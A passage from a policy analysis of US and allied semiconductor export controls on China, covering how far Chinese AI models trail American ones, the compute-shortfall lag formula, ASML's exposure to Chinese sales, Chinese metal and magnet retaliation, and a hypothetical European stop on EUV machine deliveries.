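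In *Chip War*, the historian Chris Miller blames much of the Soviet lag in chips on the decision to copy American designs. By the time Soviet factories could make a copy, American companies had moved on to newer ones. Copying a design also didn't teach Soviet engineers how to manufacture the chip reliably, which required precise machines and very pure materials.

The embargo encouraged East Germany to try to become self-sufficient in chips. The country spent heavily on its own chip industry in the 1980s and evaded the embargo where it could. In 1988 its engineers presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a one-megabit memory chip. Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years, and East Germany never managed to make them in large numbers.

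CoCom's record shows that guaranteed customers are not enough to build a competitive industry. The embargo's effect on the Soviet bloc is hard to separate from the damage central planning did throughout the same period. Companies also broke the embargo. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary illegally sold the Soviet Union machines for milling quieter submarine propellers. China is in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was, because its toolmakers compete with each other, its fabs sell to the world's largest electronics industry, and its engineers have worked with the best foreign machines for decades.

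### Delay now against dependence later

Even if a ban speeds up Chinese toolmaking, it could still be a net benefit to the countries imposing it, depending on when AI capability matters most.

Suppose the United States and its allies stop selling immersion machines to China in 2027, and Chinese fabs can keep expanding from their stockpiles until the end of 2029. Suppose also that the ban leads Chinese toolmakers to replace the foreign machines by 2034 instead of 2038. These dates are invented to illustrate the order of the effects.

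| When AI capability matters most | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | Very little, because fabs are still installing stockpiled machines |
| 2030–2033 | China makes fewer advanced chips than it would have |
| 2034–2037 | China has its own machines, when it would otherwise still have depended on foreign ones |
| 2038 onwards | Very little, because China no longer needs foreign machines in either case |

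The more the ban speeds up Chinese toolmaking, the shorter the shortage and the more years of Chinese dependence the suppliers give up. If the ban saves Chinese toolmakers only one year instead of four, the shortage lasts from 2030 to 2036, and the suppliers give up one year of dependence. If it saves them seven years, the shortage lasts one year, and the suppliers give up seven. Allen's evidence that Beijing was already pushing as hard as it could suggests a small effect. The study of the 2007 rule suggests a larger one, at least for goods that Chinese companies can learn to make within a few years.

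China's dependence on foreign chipmaking tools also provides less leverage if the governments that control the supply would never cut it off. A government that keeps selling machines so that it can threaten to stop must be willing to carry out the threat later, when its companies may have even more sales to lose.

The trade-off is better for EUV than for older machines. Chinese fabs have never owned an EUV machine, so continuing to withhold them doesn't end any existing dependence, and the shortage already affects what SMIC can make. Even Fouquet supports that part of the controls. Chinese fabs already have hundreds of immersion machines, and a domestic supplier has begun production, so a ban would take longer to cause a shortage and Chinese machines would end it sooner. The Chinese alternatives are better still for etching and deposition tools, so a ban on those would probably gain the least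 time.

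## Whether less computing power has meant slower AI

Having fewer chips does not necessarily weaken a developer's AI to the same degree, because the developer can choose which uses of computing power to cut. Developers use it to train models, to run finished models for users, and to test ideas on a small scale before a big training run. A laboratory with half the chips it wants can still train a strong model on time if it turns customers away or runs fewer experiments. Running fewer experiments does little harm at first, but it leaves the laboratory with fewer tested ideas for its next model.

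### How long a lag a shortage should cause

Suppose the compute used to train the best models in the leading country grows by a factor of g each year, and a second country always has k times less. The second country then has as much compute today as the leader had L years ago, where g to the power L equals k. Solving for L gives

lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold shortfall means a lag of about 10 months and a tenfold shortfall about 17. If it grows fourfold a year, as McGuire assumes, the lags are 12 and 20 months. Large shortages are less damaging than they sound because the lag grows with the logarithm of the shortfall. Going from a fourfold to a 16-fold shortfall only doubles the lag.

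Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough check. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, although Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. The 16-fold difference implies a lag of about 20 months. But OpenAI's o3, the first American model to outscore Kimi on Epoch AI's index of general capability, came out less than seven months before Kimi.

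Better algorithms explain part of the difference. GPT-4, a 2023 model, took five times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 19 points lower on the same index. A shortage of chips causes a shorter delay if both countries learn of each improvement at the same time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, useful compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold shortfall means a lag of 10 months instead of 17. American laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so the real lag should be somewhere in between.

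Developers can also train a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reports. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Distillation saves compute, but a company can only copy a stronger model that already exists, so distillation alone cannot put it in the lead.

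The formula also requires an accurate value of k. Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, which would imply a lag of two years if Chinese developers had no other chips. They also have imported chips and rent others abroad, so their real shortfall is smaller. But a training run depends on how many chips one company can bring together, and Blablová and Rahman point out that dozens of Chinese developers share the country's supply, so each has less than the national total suggests.

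Even among American models, more compute does not always mean higher quality. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. By that measure, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

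CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then checks when American models reached the same ability. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

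V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some private ones, which developers could not easily have trained for. V4 Pro came within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics competitions, where both were close to full marks. It did much worse on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, scoring 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, but Epoch AI, which has no such role, got similar results.

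Easy tests also help explain why some reports find almost no gap. When the best models all score near the top of a test, several months of progress may add only a point or two. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure comes from scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that evaluations consistently put China months behind, and that many claims that it is catching up are based on ambitions rather than achievements.

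Other studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open models were four to seven months behind at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute warns against applying this result to other abilities. Epoch AI's comparison of general ability found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

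The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between countries. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the gap between open and closed models would disappear, but Chinese developers would still have to catch up. Alibaba also keeps some of its best Qwen models closed. The two gaps are currently similar because the strongest open models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

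| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
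| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |

(The third row comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released that model in June, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.)

These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI says open models trailed by an average of eight points on its index and by four months. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate, gaining eight points takes about seven months. The mismatch may be because the frontier moves in jumps. When a Chinese model narrowly beats an American one, its lag is measured from the American model's release date, even if a much better American model came out soon afterwards.

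The smaller gap in hacking may not last either. UK AISI's comparison covers American progress up to February 2026, before two much stronger models appeared in April. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model averaged 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The best American models averaged 28.5.

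The gap in general AI ability between the two countries was therefore about six to eight months in 2026, close to the average for earlier years.

### The chips behind DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek nevertheless trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous in early 2025, on Nvidia chips that had been legal to import. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) identifies them as H800s, a version with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China after the first American export controls.

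DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s for V3 and reprogrammed part of each chip to manage traffic between chips, which reduced the delays caused by the slow links. This shows that good engineers can get round a weak restriction. It is weaker evidence of what they could do without such chips, which the United States banned in October 2023.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters, without giving public proof, that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from sale to China. If the official was right, that model, V4, is more evidence of smuggling or access to chips abroad than of what China can do with permitted chips.

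In September 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was working with Huawei on software tools for Ascend chips, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia. Better tools would make it easier to move work away from Nvidia chips, but the announcement doesn't show which chips trained DeepSeek's existing models.

When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of its estimate for GPT-5.

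### Where developers feel the shortage

Chinese companies have mostly given training priority for their scarce chips. ByteDance and Tencent have said they would run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. This makes sense because a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and Huawei's software still makes that difficult. A chip failure causes far less trouble when the chip is answering a user's question.

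Users noticed the shortage of computing power first. In February 2025, after R1 became popular, DeepSeek had too few servers and temporarily stopped selling credit to businesses that wanted to use its models. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of the team's resources, while OpenAI could put a huge amount of compute into research. This suggests that having too little compute to serve customers can eventually slow the development of new models too.

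Developers have responded by making models cheaper to run. DeepSeek says that V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as its predecessor for its key-value cache, where a model stores what it has already read of a conversation. A chip with 60 gigabytes free for this cache could hold 60 conversations at one gigabyte each, or 240 at a quarter of a gigabyte each. The chip must still do the arithmetic for all of them, so it may not serve four times as many users, but the change saves HBM, which is the component that China finds hardest to get.

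Chinese developers' low prices may reflect competition and efficient models, so they don't rule out a shortage of computing power. UK AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek should be able to charge more if computing power is scarce, but Chinese developers are fighting a price war, and Bloomberg Intelligence expects that the industry could stay unprofitable until 2030. A company short of computing power can also keep its prices low and limit how much each customer uses.

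By late 2026 the shortage may also have begun to delay model releases. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The report came shortly after the United States restricted large rentals of chips abroad.

### Did scarcity produce China's open models?

Jin and colleagues argue that the controls changed how China develops AI as well as how fast. Companies that cannot count on foreign chips or services have more reason to value models they can run and modify themselves. When a developer publishes such a model, outsiders can improve it and run it on their own hardware, which spares the developer's scarce chips. The controls may therefore have encouraged a large network of efficient, open models that Washington can do little to restrict.

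To test this, the researchers counted how often users copied repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy announcements, three of them export controls. Copies of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 a week per repository among users they classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference is about one extra copy of each repository every eight weeks.

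However, the classification is crude. The researchers assigned activity to China or the United States by time of day, counting the first 18 hours as Chinese. If those hours are in UTC, as GitHub's timestamps usually are, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day. DeepSeek also released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 announcement, which gave people a reason unrelated to export controls to copy open models.

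Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers wrote more papers on saving compute compared with Americans. But they compared the number of these contributions rather than their share of each country's research. Suppose 5% of AI papers in both countries are about efficiency, and China's total output grows from 10,000 to 20,000 papers while America's stays at 10,000. China then publishes 500 more efficiency papers than the United States, although neither country's priorities have changed.

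The timing also suggests that chip controls alone don't explain why Chinese companies release open models. Chinese policy encouraged open, collaborative innovation in 2015, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 made open source part of national strategy. Both came before the 2022 controls. Meta had no shortage of chips but released its Llama models openly, because openness helps a company that is behind win users from the leaders. Chinese companies had the same reason to release open models, and customers who distrust Chinese servers can run them on their own. Moonshot and Zhipu became more open after DeepSeek's success, which may have influenced them more than any American rule.

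The argument is stronger for efficiency than for openness. DeepSeek probably would not have reprogrammed its H800s to cope with slow links if it could have bought chips with faster ones. But efficient methods do not close the gap with American developers by themselves, because those developers can use any method DeepSeek publishes and have more chips.

### What the controls themselves have caused

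Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so the measured lag is not a reliable measure of their effect. China might have been behind anyway, because American companies started earlier with large language models and spend much more on data centres. Given that difference in spending, part of the compute shortfall would exist even if Nvidia could sell China any of its chips.

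France is a rough comparison, because its companies can buy Nvidia's best chips. Its leading developer, Mistral, released Medium 3 in May 2025, and the model scored 135 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139 four months earlier. Access to chips is therefore not enough to put a country near the frontier. But China has far more AI engineers and a much larger home market than France, so the comparison cannot show how well Chinese companies would have done with the same access.

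China's current lag of six to eight months behind the United States gives a rough upper limit on the controls' effect. They have set China back by at most that much, unless it would have taken the lead with free access to chips. They may also have had almost no effect on China's best models so far. Statements from DeepSeek and Alibaba make that less likely, since both companies describe trade-offs caused by a lack of compute, although developers also have an interest in blaming their shortcomings on chips.

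The controls may have worked even if the gap has stayed steady, because Chinese developers might have closed it with more compute. The gaps measured so far also come from a period when Chinese companies could still use legal imports, stockpiles and rented chips. Reducing those supplies could have a larger effect than the controls have had so far.

The November 2026 restriction on renting chips could provide better evidence. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap may grow to nine months, but its forecast also depends on new defences against distillation. American companies released stronger models at about the same time, and one widely used ranking changed its tests, so a wider gap alone won't show the cause. A better test would compare Chinese developers that relied heavily on rented chips with those that mostly own theirs. Both groups face the same defences and American competition, so if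 the renters fall further behind over the next year, the loss of compute is the most likely reason.

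## What the controls cost other countries and the toolmakers

The benefit of delaying Chinese AI by a few months has to be weighed against the burden the controls place on other countries and companies. ASML earns about €9 billion a year in China, and some other toolmakers depend on Chinese customers even more. Tighter controls could also raise the price of ordinary chips and lead China to retaliate against European industry. Countries in neither bloc need American permission to import AI chips.

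### ASML's sales to China

China accounted for 33% of ASML's machine sales in 2025, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. AllMind AI's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, which summarizes a news article, puts China's share of all ASML's 2025 sales at about 29%. The figures probably differ because the second also includes servicing and upgrades.

China's share of ASML's sales can be both 33% and 29%, because the first figure covers only machines and the second covers all sales. ASML's 2025 accounts show €24.5 billion of machine sales and €32.7 billion of total sales. At those percentages, Chinese customers paid €8.1 billion for machines and €9.5 billion in total, which leaves €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades. That is close to the $1–1.5 billion usually cited for Chinese service revenue, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over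 MATCH Act* (2026).

Mixing the two measures can also create a false trend. Caixin Global (2026) gives China's share as 29% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, but the 2024 figure appears to cover all sales and the other two only machine sales.

| Year | Machine sales | China's share | All sales | China's share | Total from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €21.9bn | 29% | €27.6bn | 26% | €7.3bn |
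| 2024 | €21.8bn | 41% | €28.3bn | 36% | €10.2bn |
| 2025 | €24.5bn | 33% | €32.7bn | 29% | €9.5bn |
| 2026 (forecast) | – | – | €44–45bn | About 20% | About €9bn |

China's share of ASML's sales has nearly halved since 2024, but Chinese customers' spending has fallen by only about an eighth. The share fell mainly because sales to everyone else are on course to grow by about half in 2026. China's share also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* reports that it rose from 14% of machine sales in the second quarter of 2026 to 23% in the third.

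### What a wider ban would cost ASML

Losing both immersion machine sales and servicing in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating profit by 16–17%, before counting any replacement sales, according to AllMind AI. The figures seem to come from Bank of America, though IO+ attributed them to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, and reported them as the expected effect of a servicing ban.

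In 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Reuters that limits on servicing some high-end machines would not significantly affect the company's outlook to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. He was discussing a restriction on a few Chinese fabs, so his comment is weak evidence of how ASML would fare under the MATCH Act, which would restrict servicing far more widely.

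ASML's accounts suggest it could lose about €7 billion, or a fifth of its 2025 sales, which is a higher percentage than Bank of America estimated. China cannot buy EUV machines, and ASML's sales of machines other than EUV and immersion came to only €2.6 billion worldwide in 2025. Even if China bought all of those, it must have spent at least €5.5 billion on immersion machines. Servicing makes up the rest of the €7 billion. Bank of America's percentage may be lower because it is for 2026 or later, when China accounts for less of ASML's sales.

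### Whether Chinese sales pay for research

ASML's accounts help test the claim that Chinese sales fund Western toolmakers' research. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, the company spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, or 14.4% of its sales. It still made an operating profit of €11.3 billion after this spending, and it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders.

If ASML had lost all €9.5 billion of its Chinese sales that year and replaced none of them, it would have lost about €5 billion of profit at its average gross margin of 52.8%. It would still have made an operating profit of €6.3 billion without cutting its research budget. ASML might have cut research anyway, since companies often budget it as a share of sales. At 14.4% of sales, the cut would have been €1.4 billion.

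ASML also has other customers waiting. At the end of 2025 it had €46.5 billion of unfilled orders, more than a year's sales. By October 2026, demand from the AI boom exceeded the capacity it had planned for 2027 and 2028, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (Kotasthane, 2026) reports that ASML plans to expand its capacity for both EUV and DUV machines by 30% in each of the next two years.

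But a long queue for EUV machines does not help ASML sell immersion machines. China accounted for at least half of ASML's immersion machine sales by value in 2025, so other customers would have had to at least double their purchases to replace it. ASML described its mainstream business outside China as weak that year. The planned DUV expansion suggests that demand has since improved, though probably not by enough to replace China immediately. ASML could afford its research without China during the present boom, but a ban would be harder to absorb during a slump.

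The research argument is stronger for some of ASML's competitors and partners. In their financial years ending in 2025, Applied Materials earned roughly 30% of its revenue in China, Lam Research about a third and Tokyo Electron about two-fifths. None has a monopoly like ASML's in EUV. They also sell etching and deposition tools, where Chinese companies have made some of their largest gains, so sales they lose in China may be harder to win back.

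Bakolia reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* that Nicole Maes, a Dutch MP for the conservative VVD, called the MATCH Act "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy." Kotasthane points out that ASML makes up about a quarter of the Amsterdam stock exchange's value and that the government has committed €2.5 billion to infrastructure to keep the company in Veldhoven. The stock market figure exaggerates the danger to the Dutch economy, because ASML's shareholders live all over the world and its sales outside China are growing fast.

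The chip conflict even brings ASML some business. The company has projected that 5–10% of the world's fab capacity in 2030 will exist because governments wanted it for political reasons, and those fabs will need lithography machines. Taxpayers and chip buyers pay for this capacity, which the market alone would not have built.

### Why a DUV ban reaches cars and consumer goods

The finest wiring in a typical 28 nm chip repeats about every 90 nm, a half-pitch of 45 nm. That is too fine for a dry DUV machine to print in one exposure, but an immersion machine can do so easily. A fab can therefore use the same immersion machine to make a 28 nm controller chip for a car or, with multi-patterning, a 7 nm AI processor. A ban on selling these machines anywhere in China stops both uses.

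China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to Hindustan Times, which gives no source for the figure. A ban on new machines would eventually stop Chinese fabs from expanding that output. If world demand grew by 6% a year while Chinese output stayed flat, fabs in other countries, which make the remaining third, would have to increase their output by 18% in the first year to meet it. If China's true share is only one-third, they would need to increase their output by 9%.

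ASML could sell those fabs the machines it no longer sold to China, so the shortage need not last. But a new fab usually takes two or three years to build and costs more in Europe or the United States than in China. Many car chips would not be affected, because their features are large enough to make with dry lithography machines.

Wennink warned in January 2023 that a broad DUV ban could disrupt supplies for computers, cars and smartphones, according to Fortune (2023). Governments then chose narrower controls, so nobody has tested his prediction.

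Memory buyers may have more to lose, because prices were already rising sharply in 2026. According to trade figures in an article by Zhang, China's chip exports reached $256.75 billion in the first eight months of the year, 103.9% more than a year earlier. The average price per chip rose by 95.8%, so the number of chips exported grew by only about 4%. Some of the price increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive chips, but a memory shortage would also raise the average.

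The memory industry has been counting on new Chinese factories to bring prices down. A ban would eventually limit that drop for buyers, but not immediately, because CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled machines. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would benefit from the higher prices.

### Chinese controls on metals and magnets

China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and most of its rare-earth magnets. It has restricted exports of these and other materials in several steps, often soon after a foreign government restricted something China needed.

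| Start or announcement | Chinese measure | What came shortly before | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch and Japanese controls on tools | Not suspended |
| September 2024 | Licences for antimony | No single trigger | Not suspended |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of all three to the United States | American controls on tools and HBM | 27 November 2026 |
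| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | American tariffs | Not suspended |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, including on some foreign-made goods | The American rule on affiliates of listed companies | 10 November 2026 |

The October 2025 measures, modelled on American law, would have required a Chinese licence for certain foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. A €1,000 motor containing €1 of Chinese rare earths could have needed a licence. Beijing suspended these measures, and the ban on exports to the United States, after the trade truce of autumn 2025. Because both suspensions ran only to November 2026, Beijing could threaten to restore the restrictions while Congress was deciding on the MATCH Act.

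The damage depends on how easily buyers can find another source. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete halt to Chinese exports of gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of its annual output. Magnets were a more immediate problem. After China began requiring licences to export them in April 2025, some European suppliers of car parts had to stop production lines while they waited for approvals. But China imposed those licences in response to tariffs, so not all of this harm should count as a cost of the chip controls.

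China would probably retaliate further against the MATCH Act. IO+ reports that under new Chinese decrees, foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore be punished in China for obeying an American law that required it to stop servicing a Chinese customer's machines. The threat is credible because ASML has staff and property there.

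### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which often cost a few cents each. The United States put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended the Entity List rules to companies owned by listed firms, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company's management would move technology and production out of Europe.

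China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sends most of them to China for cutting and packaging, so its European fabs could not supply customers on their own. A car can contain hundreds of these chips, and carmakers have to test a replacement before using it.

Bosch, the German car-parts maker, cut some workers' hours in Germany and Portugal. Honda, which had to halt production in Mexico, estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or $1 billion. European carmakers warned of stoppages but mostly avoided them by drawing on stocks and finding other suppliers.

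Beijing agreed in late October to resume the exports, after talks between Xi and Trump, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). The worst of the disruption therefore came from an export ban that lasted only about a month. A longer ban could have done much more damage once companies had used up their stocks.

The dispute is better evidence of how China can retaliate than of what export controls cost, because the Dutch government had intervened in a Chinese-owned company, a more direct provocation than refusing a licence. It shows that China also has chokepoints, even in cheap products that European companies know how to make.

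### Access to AI chips outside both blocs

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to more than 40 countries beyond China, including Vietnam and much of the Middle East. The United States wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through those countries, but the rule also slowed purchases by local companies and governments.

The Biden administration's January 2025 framework would have gone much further. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could import AI chips largely without restriction, while countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Around 120 countries were in the middle group, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members.

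Each country in the middle group would have been limited to chips totalling 790 million points on BIS's processing-power score through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Nvidia ships that much computing power in less than a day at its 2026 rate. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s would not have counted towards the limit, and companies that met American security requirements could have exceeded it.

The framework's effect on growth is impossible to measure because the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. At most, it may have led some investors to delay projects for a few months. The administration has since preferred deals with individual countries, in which poorer countries have less to offer. In November 2025, it allowed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips.

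Cost is often a bigger obstacle to building local AI than export licences are. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind leading models, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a leading model would cost 8 to 43 times as much in three years as it does today. Most countries could not keep up even with unlimited access to chips. Running existing models on local computers costs much less, and a small country needs far fewer chips to do it.

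Some countries have gained from the controls on China. Malaysia attracted data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, though the American restrictions of November 2026 put some of that business at risk. The potential loss of local AI capacity is less clear, since a data centre that serves foreign customers may employ few people and leave little computing power for local developers.

Countries that import AI services face a similar risk. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries. They recommend that smaller states keep open models available as a backup. The strongest open models are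 Chinese, so a country that relies on them may become less dependent on the United States but risk political trouble with it.

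## What would follow if Europe stopped supplying or servicing lithography machines

The United States can cut other countries off from AI services, but American AI companies depend on Dutch lithography machines to make the chips that run those services. Advocates of a middle-power coalition want to use that dependence as leverage. In the most direct version of their plan, the Netherlands or the EU would refuse to supply the machines to any buyer, including fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. This is hypothetical, since European governments are currently defending ASML's freedom to export.

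An EUV stop would directly affect few companies. Semiconductor Engineering names only five that use EUV in volume production: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2026 and the United States for 13%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A stop that covered only American fabs would do little, because American AI companies could still buy chips from Asia.

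Refusing export licences would also not stop sales within the EU. Intel is expanding in Ireland, and ASML can ship machines there from the Netherlands without a licence. To withhold machines from everyone, the Dutch government would have to order ASML itself to stop supplying them or get the Irish government to cooperate.

### Why a stop on new machines freezes output

Fabs would keep the machines they have, so they could go on making as many chips as before. They would lose the growth that new machines would have brought. Suppose fabs have F machines and ASML would have added a more each year. After t years without deliveries, their output as a share of what it would have been is

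share = F ÷ (F + a × t)

With 300 machines installed and 70 added a year, fabs would have 300 after one year instead of 370 if deliveries stopped, so output would be 81% of the expected level. After three years they would have 300 instead of 510, and output would be 59% of the expected level. Output would fall to half the expected level after a little over four years, which is the number of installed machines divided by the number normally added each year.

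The real figures are somewhat higher and rising. ASML's list, which Bloomberg saw in 2026, has 314 EUV machines in operation, and later deliveries should bring the total to roughly 350 by the end of the year. The table compares ASML's delivery figures with those that Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, gave in early 2026 in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

| Year | EUV deliveries, Patel | EUV deliveries, ASML |
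|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 48 |
| 2026 | About 70 | About 65 |
| 2027 | About 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | – | About 110, if a further expansion goes ahead |
| 2030 | A little over 100 | – |

(ASML's figures from 2026 onwards leave out its newest type, High-NA EUV, which it sells in very small numbers.)

Patel's forecast was slightly too high for 2026 and has since become too low for later years. In April, ASML (2026) was aiming for at least 60 machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) had raised its 2026 figure to 65. Its expansion for 2028, if it goes ahead, would take output past Patel's figure for 2030.

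If deliveries stopped at the end of 2026, the 350 installed machines would be 80% of the planned fleet after one year, 64% after two and 53% after three. The three-year figure assumes that ASML would have delivered 110 machines in 2029, as in 2028. The shortfall would be larger if ASML had planned to grow faster.

Counting machines understates the loss a little, because newer ones work faster. The current model can expose 230 wafers an hour, and its successor, due in 2027, can expose 260. The newsletter Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* (2026) assumes an average of 200 wafers an hour for the machines already installed. If the 2027 deliveries ran at 230 and later ones at 260, the share after three years would be 48% instead of 53%.

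### The delay before anyone runs short of chips

A new EUV machine takes months to start producing finished chips. ASML takes it apart in Veldhoven, ships it in pieces, and rebuilds and tests it at the customer's fab, which takes four to six months according to Live in the Future. A wafer then needs up to six months to become finished chips, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the whole process at more than a year when the machine goes into a new production line.

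A stop at the end of 2026 would therefore hardly reduce chip supplies before 2028. Output would rise during 2027 as fabs brought the previous year's machines into use. The 80%, 64% and 53% figures would apply at about the end of 2028, 2029 and 2030, respectively.

Chinese fabs prepared for controls by ordering early, but buyers of EUV machines could hardly do the same. ASML's capacity for 2027 is almost fully booked, and Patel explains that ASML cannot expand it quickly because the machine's main components come from small, highly specialised workforces, such as the mirror makers at Zeiss. If fabs were warned of a stop, they could stockpile spare parts more easily than machines.

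How long the shortage lasted after the stop ended would depend on what ASML did during it. If ASML kept building machines and stored them, customers could recover most of what they had lost within a year or two. If it shut its production lines, its suppliers might lose skilled workers who are very hard to replace, and the shortage would last much longer.

### From machines to data centres

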